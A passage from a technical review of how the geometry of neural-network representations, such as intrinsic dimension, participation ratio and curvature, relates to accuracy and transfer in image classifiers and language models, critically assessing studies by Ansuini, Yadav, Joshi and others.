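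The hardest artificial test used a version of ResNet50 that locates 12 points on a mouse's body in photographs. The latent variables were the 24 coordinates of those points, whose distribution is far from Gaussian. The errors the formula predicted were slightly off, but a linear fit to them explained 98.8 per cent of the variation in the measured error. The test compared layers of one network, so it does not show how well the formula would rank different networks.

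*How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026), an article from Chung's institute, presents the formula as covering both brains and AI systems. The evidence for AI systems consists of these small networks and the mouse network.

Other linear readouts may behave similarly. In every dataset they analysed, Wakhloo and colleagues found that the errors of their simple readout correlated strongly with those of a support vector classifier, which is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin. The theory does not cover non-linear readouts, or test inputs from a different source than the training examples. Calculating *c*, *f* and *s* also requires knowing the latent variables, which is easy when they describe a mouse's paws but much harder when they describe the topics of a conversation.

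The theory also yields the best possible representation for a given number of examples. If the latent variables have variances ω₁, ω₂ and so on, the layer should give the *i*-th one a variance proportional to

ωᵢ / (2*p*ωᵢ + π Σω).

If two variables have variances 4 and 1, the first should get about three times the variance of the second when there is a single example, but only 1.06 times when there are 100. The optimal dimension therefore starts low and rises with the number of examples. High-variance variables affect more of the random tasks, and it is better to ignore the others until there are enough examples to learn from them.

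This appears to contradict Sorscher and colleagues, who found that high dimension helps most when examples are few. Both formulas favour high dimension if everything else stays fixed, but Wakhloo and colleagues point out that it cannot, because the quantities constrain one another. Spreading variance over more directions takes it from the directions that carry most of the useful signal. The sign of a quantity's effect in a formula is therefore a poor guide to whether a network should increase that quantity.

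### Error as a power of model or dataset size

A separate line of theory asks how quickly error falls as models or datasets grow. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the observation that a network's loss, the error measure that training minimises, often falls as a power of its number of parameters:

loss ∝ (number of parameters)^(−α).

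The derivation models the network as dividing a *d*-dimensional data manifold into small cells and fitting a linear function to the true function in each. Halving the width of the cells requires 2^*d* times as many cells, and so about 2^*d* times as many parameters. If the true function is smooth, the error of each linear fit shrinks with the square of the cell width, so the squared error shrinks with the fourth power. Halving the width therefore cuts the loss by a factor of 16. This means that loss scales with the number of parameters *N* as *N*^(−α), where α = 4/*d*.

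If *d* = 20, α is 0.2, and a network with ten times the parameters has 37 per cent lower loss. If *d* = 40, α is 0.1, and the reduction is 21 per cent. Halving the loss takes 32 times the parameters when *d* = 20 and 1,024 times when *d* = 40.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this with "teacher" networks that computed random functions of 2 to 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate each teacher, then estimated *d* with TwoNN in the students' last hidden layer. The estimates agreed closely with 4/α. In a sharper test, the teacher added separate functions of three and six inputs. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two parts' dimensions, but the loss fell at the rate set by the six-input part alone. The theory had predicted this, since a network can learn the parts separately.

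Simple image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also fitted well. For GPT-2, an early language model, published scaling results imply 4/α ≈ 53, while the measured dimension was 90 or more. The theory allows this gap, because it states only that α is at least 4/*d*, with equality for functions that have no special structure. But any dimension above 53 would have satisfied the inequality, so the test was weak. TwoNN also tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so the true gap may be larger. The tokens of a single passage gave a dimension of only about 7, so Sharma and Kaplan doubted that one number describes the data at all scales.

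Their derivation gives the exponent for the number of parameters, assuming unlimited data, and they note that exponents for dataset size are often similar. Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues (2026) address dataset size directly in *Representation Gap*. They define the representation gap as the average squared distance from a point on the data manifold to the nearest point that the model can produce. With *n* examples spread over *d* dimensions, neighbouring examples are about *n*^(−1/*d*) apart, so the gap falls as *n*^(−2/*d*). Halving it would take about a thousand times as much data for *d* = 20 and about a million times as much for *d* = 40.

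A model with built-in symmetry can do better. If a surface looks the same after any rotation about an axis, a model with this symmetry built in needs examples only along the axis, which reduces *d* from two to one.

The exact law applies to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and assumes that the model can produce only its training examples and their symmetric copies. For networks that predict labels or values, Perera and colleagues proved only an upper limit on the gap. They confirmed the law on synthetic shapes such as spheres and cubes. They also estimated dimensions for real images, including 13 for handwritten digits and 18 for CIFAR-10, but did not check whether a trained image model improves at the corresponding rate.

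Both scaling theories concern new samples from the same source. They imply that low dimension is good for the task the network was trained on, but they contain no term for a different task.

### Low dimension for old classes, discarded directions for new ones

Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky compare the capacity and few-shot formulas and note that higher dimension reduces few-shot error but also reduces capacity. For example, a layer might have 2,048 units, the width of ResNet50's feature layer, and classes with a signal of 0.4, or a squared radius of roughly 2.5. The two theories define dimension slightly differently, but if both values rise from 25 to 100, the error after one example falls from 16 to 2.3 per cent, assuming no overlap. The number of classes that the layer can separate under random groupings also falls, from about 115 to about 29.

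The formulas differ because capacity requires every point of every class to be on the correct side of the boundary, and each extra direction of variation adds another way for a point to fall on the wrong side. A prototype readout tolerates a few mistakes, and its boundary depends on averages, in which variation over many directions largely cancels out.

Low dimension may also hurt performance on new classes by reducing the signal. If training has removed the differences between Siamese and Persian cats, their centres coincide, *S* is zero and the error is 50 per cent, regardless of the number of examples or the dimension of the remaining variation.

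The formula of Wakhloo and colleagues can be used to calculate how much discarding latent variables raises the error on new tasks. Suppose tasks depend on ten independent, equally variable latent variables, and a layer represents five of them perfectly and drops the rest. Then *f* is 0.5, and the average error on new tasks is at least 25 per cent. If the layer drops only one variable, the minimum is about 10 per cent. But on a task that uses only the five variables kept by the first layer, dropping the others would not increase that layer's error. Whether compression does harm therefore depends on which tasks come next, so it cannot be determined from measurements on the old task alone.

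Untrained networks perform badly despite having very high-dimensional classes, because their class centres are close together compared with the spread around them. Sorscher and colleagues found that in ResNet50 and similar networks, class dimension grew in the early layers and shrank in the last few, while signal rose steeply. Accuracy on new classes still improved through those last layers, so the gain in signal outweighed the loss of dimension.

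Chou and colleagues report that, among networks with similar accuracy on their training classes, those whose training classes had higher *D* tended to support better linear probes on new classes. The few-shot formula does not imply this, because it uses the dimension of the new classes. Connecting the two requires assuming that a network that keeps more variation within its old classes also keeps more of what distinguishes new ones. The similarity between old and new classes in ResNet50 supports this assumption for a network trained on 1,000 classes. The assumption may be less true of networks trained on ten, because Sorscher and colleagues found that learning of new classes improved steadily with the number of training classes.

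## Comparisons across trained image models

A formula can isolate the effect of one geometric quantity on performance, but in trained networks many quantities vary together. Several groups have looked for correlations between geometry and accuracy across sets of trained image classifiers. In most of these studies, the more accurate networks have lower-dimensional representations, but in one study, which uses a different measure of dimension, they have higher-dimensional ones.

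### Lower intrinsic dimension in more accurate networks

Most later work builds on a study in which Ansuini and colleagues compared 14 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five of ResNet. They passed about 2,000 training photographs, drawn from all the classes, through each network and used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the representations in the last hidden layer. This estimate requires no labels or test photographs. It ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. They then compared dimension with top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The two correlated at *r* = 0.94 across all 14 networks and at 0.99 among the five ResNets.

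A small network trained on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels served as a control. It memorised every training label but did no better than chance on new digits. The estimated dimension of its representations grew in the second half of the network and almost reached the maximum possible in the output layer. With the correct labels, the dimension fell towards the output. It stays nearly flat in untrained networks, so the fall seems to come from learning something that generalises. But these controls compare networks that generalise with networks that don't generalise at all, so they do little to explain why one good network has a dimension of 12 and another 18.

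Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IdEst*, found a similar pattern in 33 newer models, most of them trained on unlabelled images. They estimated dimension from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. For *n* points in *d* dimensions, the tree's length grows as *n*^((*d*−1)/*d*), so doubling the number of points on a flat sheet makes the tree about 1.4 times as long. The rank correlation between dimension and the accuracy of a linear probe was about −0.8 on ImageNet and on three other datasets. It remained strong when they measured dimension on ImageNet and accuracy on other collections, including CIFAR-100. Models trained on images with captions, such as CLIP, fitted the pattern least well.

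Yu and colleagues studied mainly ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks, and found that networks whose representations had lower local intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. Representations with lower dimension also tended to be better predictors of the most accurate network's representations, using linear regression, and of brain scans from people who had seen the same photographs. In the best-fitting brain regions, the median network achieved about 60 per cent of the best fit that noise in the scans allows. An appendix describes the correlation between dimension and fit to the scans as positive in all eight participants, which contradicts the main text and is presumably a slip.

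The correlations with dimension were strongest for small neighbourhoods and weakened as the neighbourhoods grew, sometimes changing sign. Yu and colleagues conclude that local dimension matters and global dimension does not. They use "global" to mean the same estimators applied to more neighbours, not a linear measure such as the participation ratio. The brain scans fit this conclusion less well. Their second survey covered 51 models from four families and used the neighbourhood size that had worked best for each comparison, which was 50 for accuracy but 1,000 for the scans.

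### Model size as an alternative explanation

Among the five ResNets, deeper networks are more accurate, so layer count alone ranks them correctly. Model size also predicts accuracy in Yu and colleagues' results, where the logarithm of parameter count correlated at 0.949 with accuracy and −0.756 with dimension. If size were the only link between dimension and accuracy, the two would still correlate at about −0.72 (−0.756 × 0.949). Yu and colleagues do not report a partial correlation controlling for size. They suggest that larger models do better because size lowers local dimension, but the same correlations would arise if size affected dimension and accuracy separately.

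*Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by training one architecture, ResNet-18, many times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It varied the strength of two forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training data. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training. Every network reached perfect training accuracy.

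In networks of the same design and size, stronger regularisation steadily lowered the TwoNN estimate of dimension in the last layer. Accuracy on unseen photographs rose at first, but once regularisation passed a certain strength, accuracy fell along with the dimension.

The peak dimension, which occurs in an early layer, also dropped sharply under excessive regularisation. Brown and colleagues therefore divided the peak estimate by the last-layer estimate, and found that networks with a higher ratio tended to be more accurate. They suggest that a good network first extracts varied features and then compresses them. This is plausible, but regularisation also changes the weights and much else, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of dimension.

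They also trained 16 small transformers on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. Some memorised the training examples and much later suddenly learned to solve new ones, which researchers call grokking. The estimated dimension dropped at about the same time. Its lowest value averaged 8.5 in the networks that grokked and 16.2 in those that had not by the end of training. In some runs, the dimension spiked before it fell. Ansuini and colleagues found another irregular case, a VGG-16 whose last-layer dimension fell early in training on CIFAR-10 and then slowly rose without much overfitting.

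### Other datasets and single classes

The estimated dimension also depends on the images. Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each handwritten digit, which stretched the data along one direction and lowered the input's estimated dimension from about 13 to 3. A network trained on these digits still reached about 98 per cent accuracy. The estimated dimension of its representations rose and then fell across the layers, whereas there was no initial rise with the original digits.

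In *Pre-processing and Compression*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) compared four datasets of ordinary images with seven of medical scans. They trained six network designs to tell two classes apart in each dataset, usually from 1,750 images. On average, the estimated dimension of the representations peaked 57 per cent of the way through the network for ordinary images and 35 per cent for medical ones. They infer that diagnosis relies on less abstract features, which a network can extract earlier.

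The difference is less clear in the individual datasets. The peak came at 65 per cent for knee X-rays, but at 40 per cent for ImageNet. The medical average is low partly because of prostate scans, for which the peak came at 5 per cent. Without them, the medical average would be 40 per cent, the same as for ImageNet.

The size of the peak varied more, from 6 for prostate scans to 39 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. It was roughly twice the estimated dimension of the images, and the two had a correlation of 0.89. A dimension of 20 might therefore be high for a network trained on one dataset and low for a network trained on another. Konz and Mazurowski did not compare dimension with accuracy, so their survey does not show whether Ansuini and colleagues' correlation holds for medical images.

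The correlation nearly vanishes when comparing classes instead of networks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) estimates the dimension of 895 ImageNet classes, using 1,300 training photographs of each. The estimates range from 13 to 29 but are almost unrelated to accuracy on each class.

Sampling may explain part of this difference, as it did for nouns and prepositions. Ansuini and colleagues used 2,000 photographs, only about two from each of the 1,000 classes, so their estimate must largely reflect how the classes are arranged, whereas the later estimate describes the shape of individual classes. The lower dimension in the original result therefore does not mean that each class is simpler.

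### The curvature gap between the last two layers

Kaufman and Azencot looked for a similar relationship between curvature and accuracy. In trained networks, their estimate of curvature stayed low through most layers and rose sharply at the output. They took the difference in curvature between the last two layers and divided it by the average over all layers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they compared this normalised gap with accuracy for three VGGs and three ResNets. Networks with a larger gap tended to be more accurate, but they fitted a separate line to each family, using only three networks per line.

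To get more data, they trained the six designs on the first 10 classes of CIFAR-100, then the first 20, and so on up to all 100. The gap again rose and fell with accuracy. But adding classes makes the task harder, and it also widens the output layer, which lowers the average curvature even if the shape stays the same. For example, five-dimensional representations that bend into only five other directions would have an average curvature 19 times smaller with 100 output units than with 10.

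This objection does not apply to comparisons of networks with the same number of classes. In one such comparison, Kaufman and Azencot trained ResNet-50 in four ways. The normalised gap was 8 without regularisation and 13 or 14 with each of three kinds of regularisation, in line with the networks' accuracy. One of the three, mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, made most layers about ten times flatter than in the standard network, but its normalised gap was close to those of the other two. Flatter representations are therefore not better or worse in themselves, and any useful signal must lie in the contrast between layers.

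Kaufman and Azencot also tested whether the gap between linear and intrinsic dimension indicates curvature, as Ansuini and colleagues had assumed. Across the layers of ResNet-18, the relative size of that gap did not follow the curvature estimates.

### Higher participation ratio in more accurate networks

A much larger survey found a correlation with dimension of the opposite sign. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) computed the participation ratio of the final representation in 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families. More accurate networks tended to have a higher ratio. With ImageNet photographs, the correlation was 0.50, or 0.67 after accounting for the number of parameters. The paper's main result, a partial correlation of 0.75, comes from passing CIFAR-10 images through the same networks.

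Yadav describes the CIFAR-10 result as transfer to new data but mentions no new readout for the CIFAR-10 classes, so the accuracy is apparently still ImageNet accuracy. If so, only the images used to measure geometry were new, and the task was the same. A network's depth also predicted ImageNet accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.64, or 0.61 after accounting for the number of parameters.

This result is compatible with the earlier ones, because intrinsic dimension and the participation ratio can move in opposite directions. Suppose one network places its photographs on 50 short line segments whose centres are all equally far apart. Each point's near neighbours lie along a line, so the intrinsic dimension is one, but the centres spread over 49 perpendicular directions, so the participation ratio is close to 49. If another network places the same photographs in a round, five-dimensional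 ball, both measures are about five. The first network has the lower intrinsic dimension and the higher participation ratio, and its separate segments are probably easier to classify.

The surveys also cover different networks. All 14 of Ansuini and colleagues' networks are older convolutional designs, whereas Yadav includes transformers and recent convolutional networks. Mordacq and colleagues provide the best evidence that the two signs can coexist, because they applied both kinds of measure to the same models. They trained networks with many different settings and used two rules to choose the best one without labels. Their own rule picks the network with the lowest intrinsic dimension. An older rule, RankMe, picks the one with the highest effective rank, a linear measure of how evenly the variance is spread. The table gives the ImageNet probe accuracy, in per cent, of the chosen networks.

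| Training method | Worst network | Best network | Lowest intrinsic dimension | Highest effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5 | 69.1 | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| DINO | 48.4 | 69.1 | 65.5 | 63.6 |
| I-JEPA | 49.0 | 66.5 | 66.4 | 61.9 |

Both rules avoided the worst networks, although one selects for low dimension and the other for high. This also limits Schulte and Rügamer's argument that intrinsic-dimension estimates reflect the spread of variance. The estimates and the spread may rise and fall together across the layers of one network, but they can still lead to different choices of network.

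The number of classes may also affect the sign of the correlation. If a network maps each of *K* equally common classes to a single point, with all the points equally far apart, the participation ratio is *K* − 1. That is 999 for ImageNet but only 1 for a task with two classes. Yadav's results for language models fit this explanation. Eight models fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative had participation ratios between 1.3 and 4.4, and those with lower ratios tended to be more accurate (*r* = −0.96). In four models trained on a task with three classes, the correlation was −0.94. Yadav presents these results as evidence that the measure works across domains, but the correlation was positive in the image classifiers, so a rule learned from them would have ranked the language models backwards.

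Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between "compression" and "representation quality" across 15 language models that generate text, including GPT-2 and Phi-2. Representation quality is the participation ratio of the final layer, and compression is the logarithm of the final layer's ratio divided by the first layer's. Some correlation is therefore built in, because both measures use the final layer's ratio. Yadav did not measure these models' accuracy.

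### The unreported role of the first layer

The definition of compression also raises a question about the image classifiers. It can be written as

compression = log(final ratio) − log(first ratio),

and is negative when a network reduces the participation ratio. On ImageNet it correlated at −0.65 with accuracy, so better networks reduced the ratio more. But they also ended with a higher ratio. Both can be true only if they started with a much higher one.

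For example, suppose the ratio rises from 10 to 20 between the first and last layers of a weak network, and falls from 100 to 40 in a strong one. The strong network has twice the final ratio and much more compression, because its first-layer ratio is ten times as high. In general, if accuracy rises with the logarithm of the final ratio but falls with compression, it must rise even more steeply with the logarithm of the first-layer ratio.

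Yadav computed the first-layer ratio but did not report its correlation with accuracy. The first layer does little processing, and its geometry depends heavily on the network's design. For instance, vision transformers begin by cutting an image into patches, while VGG begins with small overlapping filters. Compression may therefore partly reflect a network's family, and families differ in accuracy for many reasons.

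### Noise and projection as tests of causation

Yadav also claims that the participation ratio causally affects accuracy, in both directions. To test this, Yadav trained three networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 86 to 88 per cent, and added random noise to the activations of the layer before the output. The noise raised the participation ratio and lowered accuracy, and the two changes correlated at −0.94. Three other kinds of noise gave similar results in ResNet-18.

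Noise damages the information in the activations as well as changing their geometry, so the loss of accuracy cannot be attributed to the geometry. Accuracy also fell as the ratio rose, which is the opposite of Yadav's main finding that a higher ratio went with better accuracy among the 52 classifiers.

The sizes of the effects are also inconsistent. At the highest noise level, ResNet-18's participation ratio rose from 9.8 to 228.8, but accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. In DenseNet-121 the ratio rose by 666, about three times as much, and accuracy fell by 75.7 points. DenseNet's accuracy may have collapsed because its activations were smaller, so the same amount of noise swamped them. This is more likely than Yadav's explanation, that noise spread through DenseNet's many internal connections, because the noise entered after those connections, just before the readout.

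A better experiment would change the participation ratio without harming the information the readout uses. In ResNet-18, the layer before the output has 512 units and the readout computes ten scores, so at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the scores. Adding noise only in those directions would raise the participation ratio but leave every prediction the same.

To test causation in the other direction, Yadav used principal component analysis to remove the directions with the least variance. Keeping 95 per cent of the variance required only 14 to 16 components and lowered the participation ratio by about one. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.03 points. Yadav calls the change in geometry an improvement, but accuracy should have risen if the improvement mattered. The result does show that the readout hardly depends on the low-variance directions.

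When more components were removed, ResNet-18 stayed almost as accurate with nine left but lost about three points of accuracy with eight. That loss was larger than the loss from noise, although the participation ratio had fallen only from 8.1 to 7.4, whereas noise had raised it 23-fold. The ninth component was probably needed to separate some of the classes, because ten equally spaced class centres span nine dimensions.

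Yadav's results for CIFAR-10 also conflict with one another. In a separate experiment on 11 networks trained on the same dataset, those with higher participation ratios were more accurate. But the ResNet-18 in that experiment had a ratio of 4.1 and an accuracy of 94.4 per cent, while the ResNet-18 in the noise experiment had a ratio of 9.8 and an accuracy of 86.8 per cent. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 also had lower ratios in the experiment where they were more accurate, although the ratios may not be comparable if the two experiments measured different layers.

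### Results on the five tests

| Survey | Description | Correlation | New models | New tasks | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | Passed | Passed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kaufman and Azencot | Partly | Passed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Brown and colleagues | Passed | Passed for the ratio | Not tested | Not tested | Unclear |
| Konz and Mazurowski | Passed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
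| Yu and colleagues | Passed | Passed | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mordacq and colleagues | Passed | Passed | Partly | Partly | Not tested |
| Yadav | Passed | Passed | Not tested | Not tested | Failed |

A pass for description means the measure captures the spread of points at a stated scale, not the strict mathematical dimension. Kaufman and Azencot's measure, average curvature, passes only partly because it depends on layer width.

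Yu and colleagues chose their neighbourhood sizes using ConvNeXt models, then applied them to the set of 51 models. Twenty of those were also ConvNeXts, so only 31 came from new families. The trends were similar within two of these new families, ResNet and ResMLP. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction fixed in advance.

Mordacq and colleagues come closest to a forecast. They decided on theoretical grounds to prefer low dimension before they compared any networks, and this rule then picked reasonably good networks from three sets. They also predicted rankings on datasets other than the one they used to measure dimension. To pass the new-task test in full, the measure would have to beat a simple baseline such as probe accuracy on ImageNet, which may predict accuracy on other datasets well. But that baseline requires labels and more computation. For a ResNet-50,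 training the probe took 65 minutes and estimating the dimension took two.

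## Observations in language models

An image classifier has one representation per photograph at each layer, but a language model has one for every token of its input. Researchers therefore have to choose which tokens to include in the cloud, and their results depend on the choice.

### Which tokens make up the cloud

Many studies use a large number of prompts and record only the representation of each prompt's last token. In models that generate text, a token's representation can draw only on the tokens up to that point, so only the last one reflects the whole prompt. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) uses this method with multiple-choice questions, and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) uses it with 20-word passages. *Less is More* (2025) instead pools tokens from every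 position in thousands of texts. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) treats the tokens of a single text as a cloud of points, which gives one estimate of intrinsic dimension per text.

| Study | Points in each cloud | Models measured | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | Last tokens of 872 to 7,600 prompts | 28, including GPT-2, Llama and Mistral | Up to 13 billion |
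| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of 10,000 passages | Three OPT and three Pythia models | 125 million to 13 billion |
| Osman and colleagues | Last words of 10,000 passages | Eight, including Qwen3 and Llama 3 | 410 million to 12 billion |
| *Less is More* | Up to 60,000 tokens from many texts | RoBERTa, BERT and GPT-2-medium | Under 400 million |
| Arnold | Tokens of one text | BERT | About 110 million |

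Most of these models date from 2018 to 2024, and all are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026. The best model in Joshi and colleagues' survey scored 50 per cent on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, where guessing would score 25. Newer systems also tend to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, whereas most of these measurements were taken at a single token, just before a one-letter answer or the next word. It is an open question whether the patterns described below hold in newer systems.

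Estimates of intrinsic dimension for the same model can vary greatly with the choice of point cloud, as Sharma and Kaplan found when they measured the representations of tokens from a single passage in GPT-2. The estimate also depends on the token's position. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* reports that local intrinsic dimension is highest at the last word of a sentence, so prompts that stop mid-sentence may give lower estimates than complete sentences.

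In Joshi and colleagues' study, every prompt ends with "Answer:", so the last token is always the same. In models such as Llama, which do not add position information to the input, this token's representation before the first layer is identical for every prompt. The cloud of representations therefore starts as a single point, as it does for the classification token of a vision transformer. Part of the early rise in dimension is due to this setup, because the dimension has to rise as the layers mix in information from the question.

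Osman and colleagues distinguish a local regime, where a point's neighbours all end in the same word, from a global regime, where they end in different words. The prepositions in their comparison with nouns are in the local regime. Cheng and colleagues used random passages, which end in many different words, so their estimates cannot be compared directly with those of Joshi and colleagues.

### The peak in the middle layers

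*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* found a stretch of layers with high intrinsic dimension in the middle of the network, across five language models and three collections of text. The paper interprets it as an abstraction phase, where the model first forms a full linguistic description of its input, which later layers use to predict the next token.

The paper gives some evidence that the phase matters for other tasks. The layers in this phase were the first whose representations transferred usefully to downstream tasks, and they could also be used to predict the representations of other language models. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that linear probes for the meaning and structure of a sentence were most accurate near the peak, while accuracy on surface features did not follow it.

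These results compare layers within a model, so they can help an engineer decide where to attach a probe, but they don't show which of two models will do better on a new task. The paper's one comparison between models found that those whose phase started earlier were better at predicting text. With only five models, however, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

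Osman and colleagues tested whether the peak could result from the choice of prompts. They built 11 sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, varying the number of different final nouns in a set from one to 10,000, and used six neighbourhood sizes. The central peak appeared in both regimes and was fairly stable across these settings. It is therefore a reproducible feature of the cloud, even if Schulte and Rügamer are right that it is not a rise in true dimension.

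A second, sharper peak in the late layers was an artefact. It appeared only in sets near the switch between regimes, such as 100 nouns with 100 passages each, measured with the 64th and 128th neighbours. In these sets, the nearer neighbour can end in the same noun as the original passage, but the farther one cannot. Passages ending in the same noun cluster tightly in early and middle layers but mix with other passages towards the output, and this mixing produces the second peak. Osman and colleagues did not relate either peak to performance.

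### Layer dimension and brain recordings

Cheng and colleagues tested how well each layer of a language model predicts brain activity. They used brain scans of three people and electrode recordings from nine, made while the participants listened to podcasts. They passed the same words through the model and fitted a linear regression from each layer's representations to the recorded activity. They scored each layer by the correlation between predicted and actual activity on recordings not used in the fit. They estimated each layer's dimension separately, from ordinary text.

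Layers with higher dimension predicted brain activity better. Across the layers of the six language models and three speech models, the rank correlation between dimension and prediction score was 0.72 for the scans and 0.43 for the electrodes. For the language models alone, it was 0.88 and 0.83. The layer with the highest dimension was usually the best predictor or next to it, and never more than five layers away. Cheng and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that the layers best at predicting the next word fit the brain best. It fit the results less well than dimension did, because the last layer was always best at predicting the next word, while a middle layer was best at predicting brain activity.

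Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so these correlations rest on fewer independent cases than there are layers. Any two quantities that rise and then fall across a network also tend to correlate. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the peak in dimension moved during training and settled at about the same layer as the best fit to the brain, which makes coincidence less likely.

High dimension alone does not produce a good fit. As a control, Cheng and colleagues replaced the model with random features of each word. Even when these features had an estimated dimension above 150, their score levelled off at about 0.04, while the best model layers scored above 0.1 with lower dimension. They conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language. They also call high dimension necessary for a good fit, but this control tests only whether it is sufficient.

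Yu and colleagues found the opposite relation in image models, where lower-dimensional representations fit brain scans better. The findings are compatible because Yu and colleagues mainly compared different networks, while Cheng and colleagues mainly compared layers of the same network.

Predicting brain activity is a new task for a language model and uses a newly trained readout, so this result is good evidence that dimension can help locate the layers that transfer best. But Cheng and colleagues did not set a rule using some models and then test it on others, and such a rule would have failed for one speech model, WavLM-base-plus, where the correlation with the scans was −0.14.

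### Dimension and accuracy on multiple-choice questions

Joshi and colleagues relate dimension directly to correct answers. Their ten datasets cover news topics, film reviews, grammar, cause and effect, and four groups of MMLU subjects. They apply the model's final readout to the representation at each earlier layer to see how early it gives the letter of the correct answer.

In a transformer, each layer adds the outputs of an attention step and a small network, called an MLP, to a running total. Joshi and colleagues found that the dimension of the MLP outputs typically rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and then fell. Accuracy often jumped just after the peak. They interpret this as the model compressing its representation as it commits to an answer, but stress that the evidence is correlational.

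There are three reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The accuracy measurements use the running total, whose dimension changes more smoothly than that of the MLP outputs. An early layer with low accuracy may still represent the answer, but along directions that the final readout ignores. And in arithmetic tests on the larger Pythia models, accuracy began to rise after a low point in dimension instead of a peak. If either can mark the decision, researchers can easily find a match after the fact.

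Joshi and colleagues also test whether dimension at the last layer predicts a model's accuracy, and call it a "very weak" proxy. Among six Llama models, those with lower dimension tended to be more accurate on all nine datasets, but the correlation ranged from −0.02 on MMLU humanities questions to −0.72 on SST2, a set of film-review sentences. With only six models, a correlation must exceed 0.81 in size to be significant, and none did, although the rank correlation on SST2 was −0.94. The correlation of −0.72 on SST2 weakens to −0.46 when recomputed from the published figures without Llama 3 8B Instruct.

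For all the models that beat chance, Joshi and colleagues say that the correlation disappears. Their own figures are more mixed:

| Dataset | Correlation between dimension and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | −0.81 |
| Cause and effect (COLD) | −0.75 |
| Film reviews (SST2) | −0.66 |
| News topics | −0.28 |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | −0.02 |
| Four MMLU subject groups | −0.09 to 0.25 |

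The correlation is strong on three datasets and close to zero on most of the others. Two of the three consist of film reviews, and Yadav also found that models with lower participation ratios were more accurate on film reviews. A rule learned on film reviews would therefore fail on exam questions, and nobody could have known this from the geometry alone. Joshi and colleagues held out no models or datasets.

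They also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, which is the usual way to give a language model a new task without retraining it. More examples generally lowered the dimension at the last layer. In arithmetic tests with up to 50 examples, accuracy usually rose as dimension fell, but in some smaller models accuracy dropped after a certain number of examples. Adding examples also changes the text of every prompt, so the lower dimension may not be why accuracy rose.

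### Falling dimension during training

*Less is More* follows one model at a time as it trains. For each sampled token at the last layer, it applies TwoNN to the token's nearest neighbours, usually 128, and averages the results. The paper warns against comparing these averages between different designs, so only changes during training are meaningful.

The clearest result concerns grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising. Tiny two-layer transformers learned addition modulo 197 from 10 to 50 per cent of the possible sums. Every network soon solved its training examples almost perfectly, so training accuracy could not be used to predict which ones would generalise. The local dimension of their representations rose at first. It then fell sharply in the networks that grokked, but stayed nearly flat in those trained on 10 or 15 per cent of the sums, which did not grok.

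This agrees with Brown and colleagues' earlier experiment on division. The paper describes the signal as predicting grokking, but the dimension fell at the same time as accuracy on new sums rose. The signal therefore detects generalisation as it happens rather than in advance, though it has the practical advantage of requiring only training data.

Two experiments used ordinary language. In the first, a system based on RoBERTa learned to track what a customer wants during a conversation. Its loss on validation data (examples kept out of training) was lowest after about 7,500 training steps. But its accuracy kept improving and its local dimension kept falling until both levelled off at about 25,000 steps, so in this case dimension was a better guide than the loss to when to stop training.

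In the second, BERT learned to classify emotions in dialogue. Its local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 in the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 over later passes, while the validation loss got worse. An accuracy score that gives more weight to common emotions fell after the second pass, but one that counts all emotions equally kept rising until about the third. So as the dimension rose, the model got worse at recognising common emotions and better at recognising rare ones.

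In a further experiment, fine-tuning RoBERTa on customer-service dialogues lowered the local dimension of unseen dialogues from the same collection by 1.19 standard deviations, but changed that of Reddit and Wikipedia text by only about 0.1. Falling dimension may therefore indicate a better fit to one source of data rather than readiness for a new task. The paper reports no correlation coefficients for any of these experiments and no test of a rule fixed in advance, such as stopping training when dimension levels off.

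### Dimension and memorised text

Arnold examined whether models repeat their training data word for word. This behaviour is more specific than average accuracy, and it matters for privacy and copyright. Arnold took 1,000 sequences of equal length from the Pile, a public training dataset, and gave the first part of each to four models with about 0.1 to 6 billion parameters. A sequence counted as memorised if the model's continuation matched the original exactly.

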